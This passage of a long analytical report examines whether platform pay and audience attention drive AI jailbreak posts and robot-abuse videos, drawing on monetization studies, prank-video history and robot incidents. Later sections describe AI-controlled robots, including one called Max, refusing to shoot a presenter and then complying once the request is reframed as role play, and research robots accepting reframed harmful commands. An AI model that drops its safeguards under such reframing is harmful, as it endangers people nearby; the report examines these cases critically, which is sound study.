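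Creators of mistreatment content can therefore use a well-known way around demonetization, which is to post a mild version on YouTube to find an audience and sell the full version to subscribers. Andres and colleagues show that creators shifted work to Patreon when YouTube became less dependable, but they don't show that any of this work was mistreatment content.

Patreon is one of several alternatives. Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube*, searched the descriptions of 71 million videos from about 136,000 English-language channels for links that bring in money outside YouTube. They looked for donation pages, cryptocurrency addresses, shops, and affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission on whatever viewers buy. Such links appeared under 18% of videos, and 61% of channels had used at least one. The share of channels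 linking to a donation service rose from 2.7% in 2008 to about 20% in 2018.

Channels from far-right and anti-feminist communities used these links more often than similar channels, and used more kinds of them. Many of those channels were at risk of demonetization, so Hua and colleagues doubt that cutting off advertising money does much to discourage them. They also found that channels produced 43% more in the year after they began using outside sources of income, but they don't claim that the income caused the increase. A creator who decides to take YouTube seriously will probably set up a Patreon page and upload more often at about the same time.

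However, outrage doesn't reliably bring in this kind of money. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia et al., 2024) examined 20 controversial YouTube channels and found that toxic comments were associated with higher engagement but less monetization. The sample is small, and the researchers inferred monetization from video descriptions rather than income data. Still, the pattern fits what one would expect, since sponsors and shops need viewers who trust the creator enough to buy something.

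### X's changes in 2026

X spent much of 2026 trying to stop its payments from encouraging posts it didn't want. In March it said it would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted footage of armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated. In April it acted against clickbait and aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. According to EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators*, X cut aggregators' payouts to 60% and planned to cut another 20% in the next payment cycle. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the company would never restrict speech or reach but wouldn't pay people to manipulate the programme.

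TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) points out that when X cut payouts for clickbait, it left the posts up and didn't publicly define clickbait or say how anyone could appeal. TechRepublic argues that X was punishing behaviour its own programme had made profitable, since creators needed millions of impressions to qualify.

Creators with large accounts objected to some of the changes. X had planned to give more weight to views from a creator's own region, but its owner, Elon Musk, reversed that after complaints (Сизов, 2026, *X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент*). In August X announced a new programme, which replaced revenue sharing in September. Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's work on creator products, said the old incentives had become misaligned and creators should focus on adding something new,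 not on maximizing their payouts. She said X could have kept adding rules and exceptions but had decided it was better to start again.

X's managers clearly believed that pay was shaping what people posted. Their belief is some evidence, because they had data that nobody outside the company has seen, but it doesn't measure the effect. In April, X reduced some accounts' income while promising to leave their reach alone. Comparing those accounts' posts before and after the cuts would show how much of their clickbait depended on the money, but X hasn't published such a comparison.

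*One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned...* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a single case rather than providing such data. Robby Lefkowitz started an account called Murray Hill Guy in June 2024 because he was bored at work. He posts provocations about dating, and X has paid him a little under $80,000. He told Roytburg that he stands by about 80% of his posts and writes the rest to "get the people going". He and other creators said the payments hadn't given them the urge to post but had helped change what appeared on X.

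Lefkowitz's story fits a modest version of the claim about pay, in which people begin for other reasons and then adjust to what earns money. It also shows that it is hard to target a style of posting with payment rules. X designed the new programme to reward originality, but provocative posts can be original, and X accepted Lefkowitz on the first day.

Lefkowitz's income also suggests that X can pay far more than Techpoint Africa's rate implies. One of his posts drew over 50 million views, and his next two-week payment was "in the thousands" of dollars. At Techpoint Africa's rate of $8.50 per million verified impressions, 50 million views would have earned only $425 even if every viewer had been a paying subscriber. The payment also covered other posts, and advertisers may pay more to reach Americans than Nigerians. X may therefore pay an English-speaking jailbreaker with a large following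 more than that rate suggests, though few accounts ever have a post that popular. Polymarket, a betting site, also paid Lefkowitz $1,500 for a single sponsored post.

*X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was offering cash to invited users who post videos. People have mostly shared jailbreaks on X as screenshots, so the bonus might persuade some of them to film the process. This would change the form of the content but not necessarily increase the number of jailbreaks.

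### What jailbreakers say about their motives

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They began with the people most active in public discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

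Most of them did it mainly because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something he hadn't meant to try. Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted the public to understand that these systems break down against a clever opponent, because he didn't want people to believe that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the systems under control.

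Inie and colleagues asked their interviewees specifically about outside rewards. Some interviewees already did this work for a living, as security staff or researchers. One man said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Another thought he needed to understand the new models quickly to keep working in his field. Many mentioned getting credit from others for a good contribution, or the pleasure of a popular post. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Inie and colleagues don't report advertising revenue as a motive.

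The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and half a year before Twitter, by then renamed X, began sharing revenue. Most of the discussion was on Twitter, Slack and Discord, where nobody earned anything per view. People were therefore already breaking chatbots in public, and competing to do it well, without pay from those sites. Twitter users who goaded Tay in 2016 weren't paid either.

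For the same reason, the interviews can't show what motivates people who arrived later. Someone who starts a jailbreak channel in 2026 knows that views bring income, and may differ greatly from the hobbyists of 2022. Inie and colleagues also interviewed people who attack language models with words, mostly in text, and didn't ask about hitting robots. Finally, people tend to describe their own motives favorably, and curiosity and public concern sound better than vanity, although several interviewees were frank about wanting an audience.

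Online behaviour gives some support to what they said. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that about 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreak prompts did so only once, and sharing once is unlikely to build a business.

### Followers, reputation and jobs

One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees used to perform improvised comedy and thought of jailbreaking in a similar way. He saw publishing the result, watching people react and answering them as part of the game. A creator like that would respond to a larger audience even if no platform paid him, so attention can shape the videos without pay.

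Jailbreakers earn a reputation among their peers by being first or most ingenious, which is different from being popular with the public. One interviewee estimated that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people, and in a group that small, everybody knows who found what. The interviewees were careful about credit, and one who had written a widely read collection of jailbreaks insisted that most of the examples were other people's. Payment by the view can instead reward whoever reposts a discovery to the most people, which is how aggregators made money on X until this year. It might therefore fill a feed with hundreds of copies, whereas reputation might produce a few new tricks.

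Skill at jailbreaking can also lead to a job at an AI company, with a salary worth far more than most creators will ever earn from advertising. When ChatGPT came out, AI companies urgently needed people who could find faults in their models. According to Inie and colleagues, the companies were already learning from amateurs' online jailbreak collections. Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat as a student, went on to work for Anthropic.

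Albert had said he broke chatbots for fun, and getting a job afterwards doesn't prove otherwise. But others could see that he got one, and for a student who hopes to do the same, a clever jailbreak is a work sample worth posting where engineers will notice it. The hope of a job can't explain mistreatment content, because a video of someone choking a robot demonstrates no skill that an AI company would pay for. People who make those videos have to get their reward from the audience, in money or fame.

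Creators seem to influence what audiences watch more than audiences influence what creators make. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation...*, compared a year of viewing by 52 Americans whose political attitudes had become more extreme with that of 286 whose attitudes had stayed about the same. In general, changes in what channels produced came before changes in what people watched. Anger was an exception in the more extreme group, whose viewing habits also predicted what channels made next. The study is about politics, it doesn't examine pay, and one of its groups is small. If AI videos follow the same pattern, though, paying creators differently would change what people see, because viewers wouldn't just find the same thing elsewhere.

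### Where pay probably matters

The cost of making a video is a useful guide to whether it depends on pay. Inie and colleagues' interviewees usually spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, needed only a computer, and did it for nothing. A humanoid robot is expensive to buy or hire and may break when hit, and a long video needs filming and editing. Someone might love making such videos and still be unable to produce one every week without an income from them. Pay can therefore be necessary for elaborate robot videos even when it isn't why their creators began.

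Pay also plausibly explains much of how often creators post and how they package their videos. YouTubers stretched their videos past ten minutes as soon as they understood that doing so earned them more, and TikTok's one-minute minimum for payment probably has a similar effect. Money probably also accounts for many of the copies and compilations. The link is most direct in livestreams, where viewers can attach a request to a payment.

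Pay explains much less about the jailbreaks that appear within hours of a new model's release. The people who write them compete to be first, often in front of people they know, and many would continue without the money. Pay also doesn't explain the many people who post only one jailbreak, or who make a chatbot say something silly and send it to their friends.

Some creators fall between these cases because they earn nothing yet but hope to. YouTube's entry thresholds give them a target, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues considered whether the channels removed in 2018 would work harder to qualify again. On average, those channels did less. People who have just lost eligibility may be more discouraged than newcomers who never had it, so this is weak evidence about a first-time creator with a jailbreak video and 400 subscribers. But it does suggest that raising the thresholds, as YouTube will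 do in February, could discourage some people.

The evidence is weakest on whether pay makes the videos crueller or more dangerous. Kerkhof didn't measure either. Andres and colleagues found more posts on Patreon but no rise in the toxicity of the average post. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues mention a study by Wu and Zhu (2022) of a creative-writing platform, where authors who received advertising revenue responded to competition with more effort and novelty than authors who didn't. This is the closest evidence here to a causal link between pay and novelty, but it doesn't show that pay makes robot videos crueller, because novelty in those might mean a heavier hammer or just a different robot.

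No published study appears to measure what jailbreak or AI-abuse channels earn, or to test whether they post less when the money stops. Some of the data for such a study are public. About four in five of the Patreon creators whom Andres and colleagues followed disclosed their monthly earnings. The median was $54 and the average was $321. A researcher with a list of channels that break or attack AI systems could find those on Patreon and compare their disclosed earnings with these figures, but could not see their income from advertising and sponsors.

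## Do stunts with AI escalate as prank videos did?

Even if money mostly affects how often creators post, competition for viewers could still push them to escalate, meaning that their stunts become crueller or more dangerous over time. Prank videos are the usual example. YouTube's pranksters went from practical jokes to staged murders in under ten years, and then the cruellest pranks became much rarer. Stunts with AI have a shorter history, of which researchers have measured very little, so predictions about them depend heavily on how closely a robot or chatbot resembles a prankster's victim.

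### How one stunt leads to a worse one

Moses blames platforms for micro-escalations because, in his account, YouTube runs the market in which pranksters compete. It decides what they may post, and its recommendations largely determine which of them people see. The result is a cycle in which rivals copy any stunt that draws an unusual number of views, so viewers tire of it sooner. One creator then changes the stunt enough to stand out, and if the new version does well, rivals copy that too.

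The cycle explains why pranks keep changing, but a newer prank needn't be a nastier one. Someone whose shop intercom pranks have become stale could switch to pranks in a horse costume. The cycle leads to harm only if making a prank more extreme is an easier way to be new than having a better idea. It often will be, since anyone can shout louder or choose a more frightened victim, and viewers understand a fake kidnapping from the thumbnail alone.

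A genre can also get worse without any creator getting worse, if harsher newcomers take over the audience. Fred Beyer, one of the pranksters Moses names, seems to have stayed much the same for years. *'Jackass' and the rise and fall of prank content online*, a 2022 NBC News article by Sung, describes a TikTok video in which Beyer screamed in a public restroom until an employee threw him out. In 2026 Moses still lists him among the mostly harmless nuisances who take over shop intercoms. The more aggressive pranks in Moses's article come from other people. If that is typical, persuading established creators to calm down won't achieve much, because the pressure to escalate comes from people who want to replace them.

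### The rise of prank videos

In 2013 YouTube reported that its ten biggest prank creators had drawn about 3.5 billion views combined. Two years later, according to the analytics firm Tubular Labs, prank videos of every kind drew 17.7 billion views in one year. Tubefilter's *The Good, The Bad, And The Fake*, an April 2016 article that gives both figures, reports that some pranksters had become "increasingly transgressive" to stand out from their many competitors. Roman Atwood, for example, had made two videos in which he pretended to murder his young son in front of his girlfriend.

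The most notorious case was Sam Pepper's. In November 2015 he posted a video in which he appeared to kidnap two internet personalities and shoot one of them while the other watched and cried. More than 75,000 people signed a petition to shut down his channel. In early 2016 he deleted all his videos and apologized, admitting that he had faked most of his pranks to stay relevant.

Pepper's confession makes it harder to tell how much pranks escalated. If creators staged many of the most shocking ones, viewers saw more escalation than took place, and some of the apparent victims were actors. But fakes can also raise the standard that other creators have to meet. Jesse Wellens, who ran a large prank channel with Jeana Smith, told Tubefilter that it was hard to compete against fake reactions while trying to get real ones. Jack Vale, who had been posting pranks since 2007, said his rivals' view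 counts had tempted him, though he had resisted.

Other pranks and stunts seriously harmed people. On the channel DaddyOFive, Michael and Heather Martin posted videos in which they berated their children until they cried, then called it a prank. They lost custody of two of their five children in 2017. In June of that year, Monalisa Perez fired a handgun at her boyfriend, Pedro Ruiz, while they filmed a YouTube stunt in Minnesota. Ruiz was holding a thick book against his chest, believing it would stop the bullet. The shot killed him, and Perez later pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

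The stunt that killed Ruiz was closer to a dare than a prank, because he had agreed to it and nobody tricked him. His death is therefore an imperfect example of where pranks had been heading, though people often describe it that way. It is more relevant to some recent stunts with robots than the fake kidnappings are.

In January 2019 YouTube announced a ban on dangerous stunts and distressing pranks. People had begun to go about their day blindfolded, imitating the Netflix film *Bird Box*, and one clip reportedly showed a toddler hitting a wall. Meyer (2019), in *YouTube Bans Dangerous Stunts and Emotionally Distressing Pranks*, quotes the company saying it didn't allow pranks that make people believe "they're in serious physical danger". For the first two months YouTube removed offending videos without penalizing the channels. After that, channels could receive strikes, and YouTube would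 terminate a channel that received three within three months.

### What slowed the pranksters down

According to Sung, needlessly cruel pranks were far less common by 2022 than they had once been. She gives no counts, and nobody seems to have published a later figure comparable to the 17.7 billion views of 2015. Her account is still plausible, because in one prank then going viral on TikTok, women only stuck false nails on their toes and asked their distracted partners to rub their feet.

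YouTube's 2019 ban came too late to explain why the worst known cases ended. Pepper had deleted his videos almost three years earlier. A court had already ordered the Martins to stop posting on their channel, and YouTube had banned their second channel in 2018. YouTube said the new rules clarified what it already prohibited. The ban may have done more to keep such videos from coming back than to stop the first wave.

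YouTube's rules seem to have restrained some pranksters before 2019. Atwood and two other YouTubers, Dennis Roady and Vitaly Zdorovetskiy, released a film called *Natural Born Pranksters* in 2016. Roady told Tubefilter that its pranks could never have gone on YouTube because they broke the site's guidelines, and that the group had been willing to include anything legal. One scene involved gangsters and a gun. The performers evidently went further once they had an outlet with looser rules. The film reached the top of the iTunes comedy chart, which suggests that some viewers would pay for more extreme pranks.

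Courts acted more forcefully than YouTube, but only in the few cases that reached them. The Martins started posting again even after losing child custody, and they were still on YouTube under another name in 2022.

The timing of the 2017 advertiser boycott fits, but Sung doesn't describe any prankster who quit for lack of advertising money. A milder commercial pressure is easier to document. Vale told Tubefilter that a new business acquaintance had asked him whether he was one of the men who groped women on Venice Beach. Vale had already begun to avoid calling himself a prankster.

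Sung mostly credits viewers. Cynthia Gendrich, a theatre professor who teaches a course on laughter, told her that people tend to stop laughing once they feel empathy for the person being hurt. Sung also suggests that the Me Too and Black Lives Matter movements made people more alert to who has power over whom, and so less amused when someone humiliates a shop worker. Both explanations are reasonable, but viewers' stated opinions are a poor measure of what they watch. Beyer's restroom video had 1.2 million likes, even though many commenters said it wasn't funny.

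All of these pressures arrived within about four years, so it's unclear from the history which mattered most. But escalation can reverse. Prank videos became less cruel for a while, even though platforms kept paying for views and creators kept competing. They didn't disappear, and in March 2026 Moses could still point to popular channels that provoked strangers.

### Soda, mints and crocodiles

The closest thing to a measurement of mistreatment for views comes from videos of animals. Dropping mint candy into a bottle of soda makes it erupt, and videos of this have been popular for years. In mid-2019 some creators began to pour the mixture into fish burrows and film the fish as they fled to avoid suffocating. For *Biodiversity Exploitation for Online Entertainment* (2022), Khelifa, Mellal and colleagues searched YouTube in January 2020 and found 206 such videos from the previous year, on 43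 channels. The videos had about half a billion views in total, an average of about 2.4 million each.

Creators had uploaded 91% of the videos since October, about 188 in just over three months. In UBC Magazine's *Soda geyser viral videos target animals on YouTube*, Khelifa rounds this to 200 videos over four months and says they all followed the same script. Actors wander through the countryside as if in a nature documentary, find a burrow, pour in the soda and wait for the animal. This is good evidence for the part of Moses's cycle in which rivals copy a success.

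Ads ran on 90% of the videos. Using Social Blade, a website that publishes statistics about social media channels, the researchers estimated income at $1,282 to $10,003 per video and took the midpoint, $5,642. YouTube's actual payments could have been quite different, but even the low estimate is a large sum in much of Southeast Asia, where most of the videos came from. Viewers seemed to approve, with 4.5 likes for every dislike.

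The videos involved 31 species. Creators targeted fish most often, but also hedgehogs, a tarantula, domestic cats and the critically endangered Siamese crocodile. Their ingredients came to include toothpaste, detergent and gasoline. Khelifa and colleagues found that the running totals of species and ingredients both climbed steeply in the last three months, and concluded that creators were in "a race for creativity".

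But a running total can only go up. Suppose every creator picked an animal at random from the same list of 31. The first few videos would feature only a few species, and later videos would add the rest. The total would climb fastest when people were uploading the most, even if nobody was trying to outdo anyone. To show escalation, the researchers would need to find that the share of videos with poisons or endangered animals rose from month to month, but they don't report that share.

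Their list of ingredients also suggests that most creators stuck to the original idea. Soda, eggs and mint account for 197 of the 327 uses the researchers counted, while gasoline, insecticide, pepper spray and a gas torch together account for seven. But the search terms favoured videos with soda, so the study may have missed creators who had moved on to something worse. The method may also partly explain the sudden surge in uploads, because a search in January 2020 couldn't find videos that YouTube or their creators had already taken down.

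The study therefore documents one definite escalation, from making a harmless fountain of soda to suffocating animals, followed by many copies. There is weaker evidence that the copies became steadily crueller. Khelifa also thinks many of the videos were staged, with the animals placed in the burrows beforehand. The animals would still have been harmed in those videos.

Rules did little to stop this. YouTube prohibits videos in which people maliciously make animals suffer, and the researchers thought all 206 broke that rule, but 142 were still online when they checked again in July 2020. World Animal Protection's *Sickening animal cruelty videos rife on YouTube* describes a similar failure in 2021. After YouTube publicly promised to crack down on animal cruelty, the charity found 47 new fake rescue videos, in which people put an animal in danger to film themselves saving it. These had more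 than 7 million views.

### Kicking robots, 2015 to 2018

Engineers made the first famous videos of people attacking robots. Viewers were upset when Boston Dynamics employees kicked the robot dog Spot. Then, in February 2016, the company showed a man shoving a humanoid robot called Atlas with a hockey stick, and in February 2018 it posted a test in which a man interfered with a robot dog that was trying to open a door. All of these were demonstrations by a company that was selling robots rather than advertising space.

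*Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (Tolj, Neef and Bruno, 2026) records the view counts of 13 YouTube videos of people mistreating robots. Boston Dynamics' Atlas video and 2018 test had the most, with 40.7 million and 34.2 million views. Neither is especially brutal. People who film themselves hurting robots may have learned from Boston Dynamics that an audience existed, but the company's videos also drew many of their views because the robots were remarkable at the time.

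The most destructive attack on a robot in those years was not, as far as anyone knows, done for an audience. HitchBOT, a Canadian robot that could talk but not walk, relied on strangers to carry it from place to place. It crossed Canada and visited Europe safely. Someone in Philadelphia tore it apart in August 2015, two weeks into its trip across the United States. The attacker's motive is unknown, so the case can't be used to judge the effect of pay or views. It does provide a baseline for later attacks done for an audience, which could hardly have left a robot in a worse state.

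### Six clips from Los Angeles

By 2023, small delivery robots with names and cartoonish eyes were carrying food along the pavements of Los Angeles. A YouTube channel called Film The Robots LA posted short videos of people taunting or interfering with them. Tolj and colleagues classified how people treated the robot in six of these videos, which allows a rough test of whether harsher treatment brings more views. The view counts date from May 2025, almost two years after the uploads.

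| Upload date, 2023 | Treatment of the robot | Views | Comments per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Verbal | 3.2 million | 0.9 |
| 28 June | Verbal | 1.6 million | 0.8 |
| 3 July | Verbal and physical | 10.5 million | 1.5 |
| 4 July | Verbal | 1.0 million | 0.7 |
| 7 July | Sexual | 1.6 million | 3.9 |
| 25 August | Verbal | 0.06 million | 1.7 |

Viewers did not reliably reward harsher treatment. The channel's 3 July clip, which showed someone robbing a robot called Austin, drew more views than the other five clips combined. The 7 July clip showed a partly clothed person straddling a robot, which was arguably more shocking, but it got about as many views as a clip of someone talking rudely to a robot.

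Average views are misleading evidence that harsher clips draw more viewers, because one clip, of a robbery, accounts for almost all of the difference. The two harsher clips averaged 6.1 million views and the four verbal ones averaged 1.5 million, but the harsher clip without a robbery had 1.6 million. People may have watched the robbery because it was a theft rather than because it was cruel.

The clips don't get steadily harsher either. The day after its most successful clip, the channel went back to verbal abuse, and the last of the six clips is verbal too. At the reported Shorts rates, the robbery clip would have earned $315 to $1,050, and the August clip $2 to $6. A creator with those results might conclude that success depends on luck.

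The straddling clip did draw more than twice as many comments per view as any of the others. On a platform that rewarded comments directly, it might have brought a better return per view.

Six clips are too few to show much, and the way the researchers chose them weakens the test further. They were studying comments, so they looked for videos with large audiences, typically over a million views. The channel's less popular clips are mostly missing. If it also posted harsh clips that few people watched, or mild ones, the true relationship between harshness and views could be quite different from the one in the table.

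### From Rizzbot to the cage

Famous streamers have since started abusing robots too. In January 2025 a fan channel posted a 15-second clip of the streamer Kai Cenat and his friends kicking and mocking a humanoid robot. Tolj and colleagues report that it had 18.5 million views by May. The clip's title gave the robot's price as $70,000, which suggests that part of the appeal was watching people treat something expensive as if it were worthless.

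On 16 September 2025 IShowSpeed met Rizzbot, a robot already popular online for teasing people in the street, in Austin, Texas. It teased him too. Less than two minutes into the livestream he punched it, then put it in a headlock and pinned it down. Its owner, Social Robotics, sued him and two other parties in late 2025. Complex's *IShowSpeed Sued for Damaging Rizzbot After Punching Robot Twice* reports that the company wants $1 million.

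Most of that sum can't be for the robot itself, since a Rizzbot costs more than $15,000 to build, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed*. The company's lawyer, Joel Levine, said the robot was a total loss and that the company had also lost valuable opportunities, including appearances with the YouTuber MrBeast and on a television sports show. Rizzbot has since returned in working order and appeared on Jimmy Fallon's show. Austin police told the station that their investigation was still open. No ruling or settlement in the lawsuit appears to be public.

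The stream had more than 780,000 views when FOX 7 Austin reported on it. If it earned $2.20 per thousand views, a good rate, advertising brought in about $1,700, roughly a ninth of the cost of the robot. IShowSpeed can make far more from gifts, sponsors and publicity, but most creators would lose money by destroying somebody else's robot if the owner sued.

A year later, on 18 September 2026, Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK) put Frankie LaPenna, who is known for silly stunts on TikTok, in a cage to fight three robots. The San Francisco company had been promoting fights between robots. TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026) describes a kick to the face that sent him into the side of the cage and another to the stomach that knocked him onto his back. A smaller, childlike robot gave him less trouble. LaPenna injured his hand, according to International Business Times'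 *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights* (2026).

Barmann (2026), in *That Humanoid Fighting Robot Startup on Van Ness*, reports that one video of the fight had 8.2 million views about two weeks after it went up. Those views would be worth $246 to $820 at the reported Shorts rates, or about $18,000 at $2.20 per thousand. Neither sum would be much for REK, which has a shopfront and a set of humanoid robots to maintain, and its reward was publicity. Prada (2026), in *A TikTok Influencer Fought a Robot in the Octagon*, calls the fight promotional and notes that a person was controlling the robot, so the video doesn't show an AI system deciding to kick anyone.

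On 30 September the California State Athletic Commission ordered REK to stop holding or promoting fights "involving any human" without its approval. Its letter cites state laws that make it a misdemeanour to promote or take part in an unlicensed bout. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, posted the letter on X with the words "We made it boys". TechSpot expects the fights to move to another state or country and thinks the free promotion will help.

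These incidents are weak evidence of escalation, because anyone can make a list that appears to escalate by choosing the most memorable event of each period. In this list, a man pushes a robot with a stick in a laboratory, then streamers beat one up, and then a robot kicks a man across a cage. But hitchBOT suffered at least as much damage in 2015 as Rizzbot did ten years later, so the incidents don't show escalation by that measure.

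The danger to people has risen more clearly, and competition for attention is only one possible reason. TechSpot points out that not long ago, a slight push would have knocked over many humanoid robots. Nobody could have staged LaPenna's fight in 2016. Cheaper and stronger robots would have made such stunts more common even if creators had become no more competitive. No study appears to have separated the two causes, but a researcher could do so by following a fixed group of channels that use the same models of robot, rating the severity of every video they post, and checking whether severity rises after a popular one.

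### What could stop people when the target is a machine

Several of the pressures that worked against cruel pranks are weaker or missing when the target is a robot. A prankster's victim can hit back, call the police, sue or look so miserable that viewers stop laughing, while a robot does none of these things on its own behalf.

The prank sections of YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* cover pranks that make victims fear for their safety or that distress children and vulnerable people. The examples include fake kidnappings and fake robberies, so Pepper's most notorious video would clearly break the policy today. The policy never mentions robots, so someone could beat one every week without breaking the prank rules, as long as nobody nearby was in danger. YouTube does have a separate rule for animals, though it enforced that rule badly in the case of the soda videos.

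Sympathy may restrain these stunts somewhat. Tolj and colleagues found that comments on robot abuse were mostly negative, and many commenters felt sorry for the robot. If Gendrich is right that empathy ends laughter, a robot that seems to suffer could stop being funny, as a crying child did. But these comments appeared under videos with tens of millions of views, so disapproval hasn't kept people from watching.

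When the robot belongs to someone else, the owner can do much of what a prank victim could do. Social Robotics could sue, as could a company that operates delivery robots. This protects the robot only as property, so the protection disappears if the owner agrees to the stunt or if the creator owns the robot. A creator who owns the robot is restrained only by the cost. At $2.20 per thousand views, a creator who destroyed a $15,000 robot would need about 6.8 million views to pay for it. With a $1,500 robot, fewer than 700,000 would be enough. If prices fall that far, smashing robots could become a regular video format.

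Stunts in which a machine might injure the performer are more like the stunt that killed Ruiz than like a prank. Everyone involved has consented, nobody's property is at risk, and the creator's own fear is the main restraint. YouTube prohibits videos of adults risking serious injury and of people using weapons without proper precautions, which could cover a video like InsideAI's, with its BB gun. But it makes exceptions for professional stunts that show their safety measures, and it age-restricts, rather than prohibits, videos of adults using tasers on willing participants. A cage fight with protective gear could be either allowed or prohibited under these rules.

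California's response to REK followed the same logic. The commission could intervene because a human was in the cage, and REK can keep staging fights between robots under its order. Stunts that endanger people are thus the most likely to meet outside resistance. This makes the prank analogy strongest for the robot videos that endanger people most, and weakest for those in which people only torment a machine.

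The analogy is weaker still for chatbots. Insulting one is free, breaks nothing and puts no one in the room at risk, so creators can go as far as they like. But they may have less need to than pranksters, who look stale if they repeat last year's joke. A jailbreaker can try an old trick on a new model and be the first to do it, so frequent releases supply the novelty that Moses thinks pranksters have to get from going further. Jailbreakers can also target companies' customer service bots.

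Jailbreakers who want to go further can ask for more dangerous things, but YouTube removes instructions for making bombs and for hacking meant to cause serious harm. This rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the instructions, and it doesn't depend on there being a victim. A creator can keep the video online by blurring the chatbot's answer and telling viewers how alarming it was. The creator can then claim to show something worse than in the last video, but viewers can't check whether the answer would have worked.

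## What does a viral clip prove about an AI system?

Unblurred clips can be as hard to check as blurred ones, because viewers don't see how the creator set up the system, what they cut, or how many attempts failed first. The InsideAI video of a robot with a BB gun has more than a million views, and it is still unclear what made the gun fire.

### Who or what pulled the trigger

The scene comes about ten minutes into a longer video, in a part about military uses of AI. The presenter, Jason Howell, asks a robot called Max to shoot him. Max refuses, and refuses again when Howell threatens to switch off AI altogether. It also tells him that nobody can get around its safety features. Max agrees and fires only after Howell reframes the request as role play.

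PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* describes the equipment in the most detail. The company Scan 3XS supplied the robots, and the one with the gun appears to be a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that costs about $28,000. According to PC Gamer, ChatGPT operated the robot while a human was "helping to send commands" without interfering with the AI's instructions.

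That description leaves open what turned ChatGPT's words into the movement of Max's arm and finger. If software translated ChatGPT's reply into an order to aim and fire, then ChatGPT caused the shot. But a person may have heard Max agree and started a movement that the team had prepared. In that case ChatGPT only agreed to play a part, possibly without being told that Max was holding a gun, and the person decided that playing the part meant shooting. InsideAI doesn't appear to have said publicly which happened.

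The editing adds to the doubt. Buckley reports in *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation* that some viewers noticed Howell and the robot never appear in the same shot. The team could therefore have filmed the robot raising the gun, then somebody else shooting Howell.

RoboHorizon's *AI 'Jailbreak' Hype Masks Real Robot Threat* (2025) goes further and asserts that the video was staged and that a human piloted the robot remotely. It offers no evidence of a pilot. It argues that the G1's standard grippers aren't designed for the fine control needed to aim and operate a weapon, but a human pilot would have had to use the same grippers. If the argument is right, it counts against the robot having fired at all.

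Suspicion is still reasonable, because remote control and selective editing are common in robot videos. The journalist James Vincent, who toured humanoid robot companies, described both practices in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025). Karol Hausman, who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, aren't very good at judging which robot feats are impressive. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti complains that most shots in a Tesla video lasted two or three seconds, and says that scientific papers in his field always require uncut footage.

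Many news reports left out these doubts. NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking* said the experiment revealed "how easily AI safety protocols can be bypassed". Lam (2025) wrote in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* that it showed a robot could be talked out of its safeguards. Neither article mentions the person sending commands or the cuts between shots.

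The reports also disagree on simpler facts. Lam calls the weapon a "high-velocity BB gun", while Al Bawaba's *Man asks Robot to shoot him!* (2025) calls it a "low-powered pellet gun". Lam also describes the threat and the role play as one change of tactics that worked, but in PC Gamer's account Max refused after the threat. Lam's readers could wrongly conclude that threatening the robot had helped.

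### Possible, frequent or dangerous

People use clips like this to argue that a behaviour is possible, that it is frequent, or that it is dangerous, and each claim needs different evidence.

One genuine case is enough to show that something is possible. InsideAI's video is weak evidence even of that, because of the doubts about the trigger. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives better evidence. It describes tests in which Barez and colleagues gave text instructions to a range of AI-controlled robots. The robots rejected openly harmful commands but complied when the researchers reframed them. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. These results make it believable that Max did what it seemed to do, and they would be evidence that such behavior is possible even if InsideAI had faked everything. But the article gives no failure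 rates, so it doesn't show how often reframing works.

NDTV's word "easily" is a claim about frequency, and the video can't support it. Max refuses several times and fires once, but this doesn't show how often Max would fire, because Howell changed his request each time and may have filmed other takes.

How dangerous an AI system is depends heavily on what it can do in the world. Barez wants robots to have protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that their arms can't enter. A robot with good protections could agree to shoot someone and still be unable to do it, while a robot without them can be dangerous even if nobody has tricked it. Knutsson, in *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, discusses a genuine viral clip of a Unitree H1, another humanoid, and blames its behaviour on programming and a misreading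 of its sensors. The clip may show a real danger, but it doesn't show whether the robot's AI would refuse a harmful order.

If a person was controlling Max, the video would be evidence of a different danger. As RoboHorizon points out, someone who can drive a robot remotely doesn't need to jailbreak anything to hurt people with it.

### Why rare failures still produce clips

Even if every clip were genuine, viewers would struggle to judge how often a system fails, because creators post the failures and discard the refusals. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a chatbot fails in a fixed share of tries, *p*, and the result of one try doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is then:

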